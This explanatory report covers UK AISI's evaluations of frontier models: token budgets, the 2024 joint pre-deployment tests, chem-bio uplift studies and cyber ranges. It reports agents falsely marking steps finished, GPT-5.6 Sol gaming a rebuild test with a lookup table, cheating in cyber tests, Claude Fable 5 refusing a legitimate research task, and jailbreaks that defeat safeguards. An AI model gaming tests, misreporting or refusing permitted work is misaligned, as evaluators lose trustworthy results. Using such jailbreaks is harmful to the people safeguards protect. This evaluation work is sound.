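The institute has continued to separate quick tests from slow ones. According to its 2025 agenda, it still used fast automated tests, by then more than 80, to get a first impression of a model's hacking ability. Cyber and AI specialists then probed the model together to find the upper limit of that ability. The larger change has been in how long testers let an agent work before stopping it.

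Testers use tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to measure how much work it does on a task. In 2024 the two institutes gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, which cost much less in total than paying a person to do the task. The British institute later limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrower hacking tests. A fixed limit kept costs down and made models easy to compare, and it had little effect on results while models tended to get stuck early.

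By the end of 2025, newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Researchers at the institute and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities, gave agents these larger budgets and reported the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain cost more than the last. Even so, an average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost about $8,000, which suggests that time is a tighter limit than money during a short testing window.

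In mid-2026 the institute extended this work in *More compute, more capability*. It estimated how long a hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The researchers also found that tasks that take a person longer need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gained the most from extra tokens, so a low limit also hides some of the progress from one model to the next.

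Extra computing power does not improve results on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it could not check its own answers as an agent can check whether a hack has worked. Results from METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, also suggest that the gains may not extend to all software work. In chemistry and biology, where feedback often comes from a laboratory, the institute may have less reason to raise its computing limits.

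These findings show a weakness in the tiers. Tier 1 tests have to be quick and use few resources, and their results determine whether a model gets further testing. If they underestimate new models more than old ones, they could miss the jump in ability that should trigger Tier 2. The institute asked in 2024 how often this would happen, and the danger is now clearly real for hacking tests with low token limits.

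The institute now tests models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is working on ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Later in 2026 it released optstop, a program that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved effort on results that are still uncertain. This could help when the testing window is short, although the hardest tasks will still need long runs. The institute's cyber testers have also worked under tighter security rules since the summer of 2026.

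## What did the institute's first published reports find in 2024?

The institute published three sets of test results in 2024. In May it reported on five unnamed, publicly available language models. In November and December it published joint reports with the US AI Safety Institute on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which both institutes had tested before release. The best models could solve beginners' hacking puzzles and answer many science questions about as well as people with doctorates, but they failed nearly all tasks that would take an expert several hours. The testers also got past the safeguards of every model they attacked.

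### The May 2024 baseline

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five models, code-named Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The safeguard results include only four of them, which may be why the total sometimes appears as four. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know the models' names or whether the institute had the latest versions. They therefore couldn't match results to products, although the institute sent each developer detailed findings on its own model.

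To test hacking ability, the institute used 83 capture-the-flag puzzles from a public contest for high-school students, 12 from a contest for university students, and 10 private ones that experts had written for it. A puzzle counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts. The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles. On the university puzzles, they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on the other types. Because solutions to public puzzles may have been in the models' training data, the institute used the private ones to check for memorisation. The models did about as well on those, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the results, though ten puzzles is a small sample.

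The science test had more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the use of laboratory robots and remote laboratories. Models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list. The human experts used for comparison could search the web and take up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the experts, but Yellow gave incomplete answers more often and Green was slightly weaker. Performance also varied by topic. Purple beat the experts at suggesting biology experiments. When writing code for laboratory robots, models sometimes used functions that didn't exist.

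A language model graded the answers. It passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human graders had marked wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct ones. Its agreement with human graders on these was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 between the humans. The finding about Yellow depends partly on how the model graded these partly correct answers.

The institute also tested three of the models as agents on general computer tasks, mostly software work. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and Green completed fewer than 10%. Neither Purple nor Blue finished any of the long tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours. They usually began with a good plan but failed to test their work or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes wrongly reported steps as finished. To check whether its scaffold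 was limiting the models' results, the institute ran it on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. The scaffold scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best one at the time, so a better scaffold would probably have raised the results a little.

In the safeguard tests, most models refused most harmful questions when asked directly, but Green answered up to 28% of the institute's private set. The testers then built one simple jailbreak for each model, either a fixed template or a few steps that another model could automate. With these, all four models complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The jailbreaks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects. The answers to harmful questions were probably accurate too, but the institute did not check them directly.

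### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint report, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out on 19 November 2024. The British and American institutes ran separate tests, so each result comes from only one of them. The table compares the upgraded model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with GPT-4o. It leaves out o1-preview, which the institutes did not use in every test.

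| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 hacking tasks, technical non-expert level, solved at least once in ten attempts | UK | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| 14 hacking tasks, apprentice level, solved at least once in ten attempts | UK | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| 40 public hacking challenges, average over ten attempts | US | 26.5 ± 6.6% | 25.3 ± 6.4% | 19.0 ± 5.4% |
| 9 machine-learning tasks, average score over five attempts | US | 57.3 ± 7.3% | 46.2 ± 5.3% | 22.5 ± 6.3% |
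| Software engineering, average success rate | UK | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| General reasoning, average success rate | UK | 47% | 29% | 35% |

The figures after the ± signs are one standard error. US AISI and UK AISI showed the standard errors for the British hacking scores only on charts, but a score of 36% on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

The US institute produced all the published biology results. It used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory knowledge that includes scores from human experts. The model did much worse than the experts at planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and interpreting scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables. On 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences it did slightly better than the experts, but only after the testers gave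 it a programming tool with biology software, which the experts had also been free to use. The tool had no clear effect on the DNA-copying questions. The two institutes gave most of these results in words and charts without exact percentages. The US institute noted that it had tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons.

The British hacking tests used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private. Experts rated each task by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The upgraded model solved 26 of the 29 easiest tasks. At apprentice level it solved five tasks instead of four, and no model solved any of three tasks rated practitioner level or above.

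The testers then looked at how much help the model would have needed on tasks it had failed. In one, it had to gain administrator rights by exploiting three weaknesses. It consistently found two, but couldn't exploit the central cryptographic weakness even with hints. In another, which involved redirecting traffic on a network, it devised a correct plan once it understood the task, but couldn't carry it out. A human partner would therefore have needed enough skill to do the hardest part.

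The US institute's hacking tests used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The upgraded model solved 32.5% of them at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best reference model. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

The machine-learning tasks, which were also American, required an agent to improve a model's quality or speed. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% matches the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, but its lead over the June version was not statistically significant. The best reference score is 48% in the institutes' summary but 46% in their detailed results.

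The two versions of Sonnet performed almost equally on the institute's software tasks. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reported a much wider gap on a public test of real software repairs, where the upgraded model succeeded 49.0% of the time and the June version 33.4%. The institute's tasks were a mixture of small jobs. It acknowledged that it had not attempted some of them the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical failures as failures by the agent. Its results are therefore weak evidence that the upgrade made little difference to programming.

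Both institutes got past the model's safeguards. The British testers mainly used a jailbreak they had built for the June Sonnet from a publicly known technique, without adapting it to the new model. With one attempt per request, the upgraded model complied with 78% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the June version. But with five attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on 98% of them, so a persistent attacker would have needed only a few minutes to overcome the apparent improvement. The jailbreak worked less often on the British institute's own questions about crime, succeeding on 72% with one attempt and 85% with five.

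The jailbreak also left the model's abilities almost intact. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 60.6% without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it. In a test of harmful tasks that require tools, a simple template raised the agent's compliance rate from 13% to 84%. However, one attack that had worked on 53% of requests to the June version, given 20 attempts at each, worked on only 19% with the upgraded model.

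The US institute tried four jailbreaks on HarmBench requests and scored the answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1, but with any of the four, at least half scored 4 or 5. A helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet did the scoring, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the most harmful answers.

The two institutes concluded that other public models had shown the same weakness. They had tested only defences built into the model, not measures such as banning abusive accounts. Their shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, warned that the safeguard results alone cannot determine the model's risks.

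### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. Its system card mentioned the two institutes' tests but left out the results, which the institutes published on 18 December. Their report covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The institutes had tested a version that lacked some of the protections in the public one.

That early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and an agent's software can't run a correct command sent in the wrong format. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. After a full run they still found faults, so they returned to their practice tasks, made further repairs and ran everything again. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

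| Test | Run by | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | US | 45.0 ± 8.0% | 35.0 ± 7.6% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| Hacking tasks, technical non-expert level, solved at least once in ten attempts | UK | 79% | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| 13 hacking tasks, apprentice level, solved at least once in ten attempts | UK | 36% | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
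| Machine-learning tasks, average score over ten attempts | US | 47.7 ± 4.0% | 48.7 ± 6.9% (o1-preview) |
| Software engineering, average success rate | UK | 50% | 67% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| General reasoning, average success rate | UK | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

The US hacking result was the only clear sign of progress. On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. It also kept solving new challenges late in its 100-message allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped. Specialists from two American security agencies read transcripts of the runs and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

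In the British hacking tests, by contrast, o1 did slightly worse than the upgraded Sonnet, though mostly within the margin of error. The table's 36% for o1 at apprentice level is uncertain. It appears in the detailed results and in a separate summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but the findings at the start of the technical report's hacking chapter give 46%, level with Sonnet. Solving five of the 13 tasks would give 38% and solving six would give 46%, so the 36% may be an error. The British institute said it had too little time to find the upper limit of o1's abilities.

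Trouble using tools may explain part of o1's poor software score. In one group of tasks, the agent had to use external tools that might contain bugs, and to give a corrected answer when they did. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 72% of its attempts and o1 in 24%. Without that group, o1's deficit in software engineering would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 12. But o1 did better than Sonnet on some other tasks that involve tools. On GAIA's hardest questions, which need web browsing and reasoning, it succeeded in 26% of attempts and Sonnet in 12%.

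In biology, where again only the US institute published results, o1 did about as well as the best reference models. It matched the human experts at reading tables and trailed them in the other four subjects, though software tools brought it close to their level on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It also reached the experts' level on the 33 DNA-copying questions when the testers ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

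The US institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the models had to write their own answers, and most scores fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379. A multiple-choice version would hide such an error if 380 weren't among the options. Scores probably fell partly because the models could no longer guess by elimination and partly because the marking was strict.

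### What a small difference can show

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 61%. The upgraded Sonnet solved 14, or 35%, with an interval of 20% to 50%, calculated the same way. Each challenge is scored 1 or 0, so the standard deviation of o1's scores is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.50. The two institutes divided this by √39, the square root of one less than the number of tasks, to get a standard error of 0.080. The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 16 percentage points, either side of the score.

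These intervals overlap widely, but they slightly understate the evidence for a difference because both models attempted the same challenges. o1 solved the 14 that Sonnet solved and four more, and neither solved the other 22. If the models were equally good, and each was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. The result suggests that o1 was better at this kind of challenge, but it isn't strong evidence.

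The same model's scores also changed between the two reports. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British institute's 14 apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% on 13 in December, which probably means it solved five tasks and then six. That change is larger than Sonnet's lead over its predecessor in November. On the machine-learning tasks, the June Sonnet fell from 46% to 30% after the US institute changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. The standard errors do not cover changes of this kind. Even scores on a simple question test can vary with the set-up. On GPQA, a public set of difficult science questions, Anthropic reported 65.0% for the upgraded Sonnet and the British institute got 60.6%, perhaps because the institute used different prompts or a different subset.

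Some differences in the reports are too large to be easily explained by chance. The upgraded Sonnet scored 90% on the easiest British hacking tasks, more than three standard errors above GPT-4o's 52%. A gap of five or ten points on a few dozen tasks doesn't show which model is better or rule out a real improvement, but it does suggest that the new model has not improved enormously on those tasks. Several small gaps in the same direction would be better evidence, but the British and American hacking tests of o1 gave conflicting results.

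### What came after

Later models surpassed most of these results within about a year. According to AISI, the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average by December 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The 36% in the joint reports counts tasks solved in at least one attempt, so the gain since then is larger than a comparison with 50% suggests. The only success above apprentice level that the institutes singled out in the 2024 reports was one practitioner-level task, which the upgraded Sonnet solved in the December tests. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. By the end of that year, models had also far surpassed PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tests.

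The computing limits in the 2024 tests seemed reasonable at the time. The US institute found that cutting the upgraded Sonnet's allowance on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one point, and inferred that a larger allowance might add only a little. A month later, o1 was already making better use of long runs. UK AISI's 2026 work on computing limits suggests that part of the rise since 2024 comes from longer runs.

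The two bodies do not seem to have published a third joint report on an unreleased model. UK AISI's blog lists the two joint evaluations of late 2024, followed by posts on its research plans and grants in spring 2025. The two bodies later assessed Kimi K3, but that was an open-weight model. UK AISI has since published some findings about named models on its own, such as a September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra's conduct in simulated attacks.

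## How does the institute test for chemical and biological misuse, and what has it found?

The institute tests models on safer stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon, because it cannot ask them to help make a real one. By late 2025 the best models beat people with doctorates on its questions about biology and laboratory problems, and novices with AI help were much better at writing experimental plans. It is less clear whether novices can carry out those plans. The largest public trial, which the institute did not run, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

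### A stand-in for each stage

A person trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would have to understand the science, plan the work, obtain information and materials, and fix failed experiments. Testing directly whether a model helps someone do all this would be dangerous and illegal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, describes the usual alternative, which is to have participants make something similar to the dangerous item. The results then depend on how similar the substitute is to the real item. A laboratory may also have equipment for only one of several possible techniques, so a model that recommends another could look useless even if its advice was good.

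The institute tests knowledge, the easiest stage to test, with two private sets of more than 280 open questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover subjects such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. To test planning, it sets long-form tasks that ask the model to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Language models grade the protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. To test troubleshooting, the institute asks about experiments that have gone wrong. Some of these questions include a photograph, such as one of a dish of bacteria, and are worded as a beginner might word them.

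The published tests cover acquisition least. In those that do, an agent with web search and biology software has to find DNA sequences in online databases and join them into a design for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. This covers information that someone would need to obtain, but no published result measures whether a model could help a person get equipment or ingredients, although the institute has published only some of its tests.

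| Stage | Stand-in | Expert score | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Open questions | 38% in biology, 48% in chemistry | Up to 60% above the experts, or about 61% in biology |
| Planning | Long-form tasks | Not stated | Feasible protocols since late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting, text only | A subset of the open questions | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% above the experts, or just over 80% in biology |
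| Troubleshooting, with images | Three anonymised tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts since mid-2025 |
| Acquisition of information | Agent tasks on plasmid design | Not stated | Found sequences but struggled to complete a design |

These results come from AISI's *Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI tested some of the models before release and others after. The report does not name them, so readers cannot link any of the figures to a test done before release.

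Scores relative to experts show percentage differences, not percentage-point differences, so a model that does 60% better than experts who scored 38% gets about 61% of the marks. On the same scale, the best models were about 40% below the biology experts in 2022 and first overtook them at the beginning of 2024.

The expert group was also broader than "PhD-level" suggests, because the institute counted some people as equivalent to doctorate holders, for example if they had spent at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person might know little about laboratory technique, and a model that beats the group's average may still know less than a specialist about the specialist's own subject. But models also outscored experts on a 322-question virology troubleshooting test given by SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit. About three dozen leading experts, who each took parts of the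 test, averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

In the plasmid tests, agents could find the right sequences from general instructions that did not name them, but they sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI still estimated that AI help might cut the design work from weeks to days, presumably for a person working with a model, since the agents could not reliably finish the design alone.

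### What novices can write with AI help

In one of its human uplift studies, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so having 4.7 times the odds does not mean that people with AI were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* nevertheless reported that they were almost five times as likely. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would be 4.7 times that, or about 1.18, which corresponds to a success rate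 of 54%, 2.7 times the internet group's. If half the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, or 1.6 times as high.

AISI did not publish either group's success rate or the number of participants. An interval this narrow would require at least about 260 protocols if each counted as an independent result, though some participants may have written more than one. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its practical size depends on the unpublished success rates.

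The institute also tested a selection of AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its grading scale. The tests are good evidence that models can write instructions that work, but weaker evidence that novices could follow them without an expert to correct their mistakes.

### From the page to the bench

Laboratory work takes skills that people mostly learn by practice, often called tacit knowledge. AISI acknowledges that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give. It therefore also tests protocols and troubleshooting, though these are still tests of written answers.

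The institute has run its own studies in wet labs, which are laboratories for work with chemicals and biological material. It found that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has published no numbers from these studies. Without a comparison group, the first finding does not show that the novices succeeded because of the model, since some might have succeeded with the internet alone. The second finding is also weak evidence, because determined participants would probably both ask more questions and work more carefully.

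The best public evidence comes from an eight-week randomised trial that the American non-profit Active Site ran in 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates in science and related subjects. They worked independently on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the group that had only the internet. The researchers had registered their design in advance and used independent judges, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the AI group made modest gains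 on intermediate steps.

Most earlier hands-on studies were pilots with ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. In one, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a marker molecule. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that untrained people are usually limited more by lack of skill than by lack of knowledge, but the study was too small to produce a significant result.

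On computer-based tasks the benefit is much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models often did better on their own than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

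These results suggest that AI can teach a novice the theory but not the practice, though a later analysis of the Active Site trial complicates that conclusion. One of the trial's tasks began with choosing the right materials and method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded in the lab, so poor laboratory skill seemed to have stopped most of the others.

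Researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reported that many of the 56 participants had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), compared with 12 in 56 (21%). The models had frequently given wrong advice.

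How long the trial's result stays reassuring depends on why novices fail. A better model will help those who were misled by the model, but it may not do much for those who lack practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, and they think future trials could find a larger benefit. The 41% is an upper estimate because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Good advice on this step was also not sufficient, since 17 of the 29 still failed.

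Specialists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against biological misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Neither argument establishes how much help a current model gives. Measuring that would take a trial at least as large as Active Site's, with 2026 models and enough time for more participants to finish.

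### Rebuilding specialised biology tools

Most of this work concerns general-purpose models and novices. Scientists also use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules, and some developers withhold the code of such tools, partly to prevent misuse. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain that biosecurity researchers used to treat chatbots, which helped novices, and specialised tools, which extended what experts could do, as separate risks. A coding agent that can build a specialised tool could connect the two risks.

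In October 2026 the institute and SecureBio published a test of this, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). Four models that were already available had to rebuild three tools, using each tool's training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The models had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance, where 100% means the two performed equally.

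All four agents matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules, averaging 99% to 102%. On ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool for designing protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101% with only the abstract. The other three models averaged 77% to 92% with the full paper, and five to nine points lower with only the abstract. An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

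No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a model. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, but nearly all the proteins they generated lacked a common structural feature that the original tool produces.

An agent could score above 100% without improving on the original tool, because it had optimised for a single measure that the tool's developers had less reason to pursue. ProteinMPNN's code is public, and the researchers found moderate evidence that some models remembered parts of it. The result for the closed-source tool is better evidence that keeping code secret may not protect a tool, but that tool was also the simplest of the three. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, so the results leave out a strong model whose abilities a helpful-only version might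 have revealed.

### What the institute withholds

The institute says it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. An attacker could learn from a full description which steps matter and what a workable plan must contain. The Chem-Bio team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). According to the government's factsheet, defence science agencies also work closely with the institute.

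Secrecy about the tasks is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging how closely the stand-in tasks resemble the dangerous ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for evaluators to state the limitations of each uplift study so that others can take them into account. The *Trends Report* has a general list of limitations but none specific to the study of novices' protocols. The institute could probably release the number of participants, their success rates and the comparison group's results safely, because they would be of little use to someone making a weapon.

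AISI's testing is separate from the work of the AI Biosecurity Lab, the government's new national laboratory for biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in addition to the public money, mostly as computing, credits and access to models. The lab will work on detecting threats and on developing vaccines and treatments faster. The announcement does not assign it the testing of unreleased models for misuse, so that work stays with AISI. In December 2025, AISI said it aimed to publish more of its laboratory results.

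## How have the cyber tests changed, and what have they found?

The institute has repeatedly had to replace its hacking tests because the best models keep solving them. In 2023 its staff tested models by conversing with them. They then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, added a measure of how long a task a model can complete, and by 2026 were having models attack simulated company networks. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of its hardest network in every run they completed. In these tests the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a faulty setting gave the models a better start than the institute had intended.

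### Capture-the-flag tasks after 2024

The institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 47 capture-the-flag tasks in 2024. By spring 2026 it had 95, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and by July it had 96. It calls them narrow tasks because each one tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. They still have four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. For comparisons with older models the institute uses 70 of them: 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

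Scores on the easier tasks rose until testers could no longer use them to compare the best models or measure how much better the next one was. The news site The Decoder reported that every current frontier model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

The expert tasks remained unsolved for longer, and no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the two harder levels and up to 2.5 million at the two easier ones.

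A few weeks later the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, perhaps five at each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's two scores, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than that, so the results don't show which model was better at hacking. The Decoder also put the gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, so only the expert tasks left room to measure further improvement.

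Another problem, besides high scores, is that a capture-the-flag task tests a skill in isolation. Someone attacking a company has to combine dozens of steps across many computers, which may take human experts days or weeks. In July 2026 UK AISI also reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability tests, so a solved task is not always good evidence of the skill it was meant to measure.

### Measuring the length of a task

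A percentage score depends on the mix of tasks, so it gives little idea of how a model would do on harder ones. The institute therefore also estimates the length of task that a model would complete 80% of the time, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need. Experts completed over a third of the narrow tasks against the clock and estimated the times for the rest. The institute bases its 80% estimate on the model's success rates across all the tasks.

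The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the model might take more or less. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It would have been longer if the institute had chosen a 50% success rate, because models fail more often on long tasks. But a model that fails half the time is less useful to an attacker who can't easily try again.

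The institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to calculate a doubling time, the number of months before the best models can complete tasks twice as long. In November 2025 it estimated this at eight months for both the 50% and the 80% measure, and it used that figure in its *Trends Report* the following month. In February 2026 it revised the 80% estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

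The revised doubling time makes a large difference within a year. If the best models can complete 16-minute tasks, then after 12 months they should manage tasks of about 45 minutes under the older estimate of eight months per doubling, and about 94 minutes under the newer estimate of 4.7 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends. The suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate, yet Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model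 at hacking at the time. But even if the best model of autumn 2025 had a figure three times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the trend would have taken about 16 months to reach eight hours.

AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Its estimate up to February was a doubling time of 4.7 months. This was fairly stable, since leaving out any single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The evidence was weaker for the longest tasks, because AISI had only six of them and few experts had been timed completing them.

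The measure also stopped being informative because of those six tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so if a model solves all of them, the tests can't show whether its limit is 15-hour tasks or 100-hour ones. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that the institute couldn't calculate a figure. Its later estimate of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens is longer than any task the suite had in May, so it probably depends on extrapolation.

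### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The institute built its first cyber ranges to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, which high scores on single tasks don't guarantee. If a model got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and could never retry a failed step, it would finish only about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). Real agents can retry, so the test partly measures how well they recover from mistakes.

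One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones. The agent had a standard set of security tools and could use up to 100 million tokens per run. That is more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically condensed the earlier part of the run. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

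Testers count the steps a model completes, so even a failed attempt shows how far the model got. Opus 4.6, the best performer before Mythos Preview, averaged 16 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

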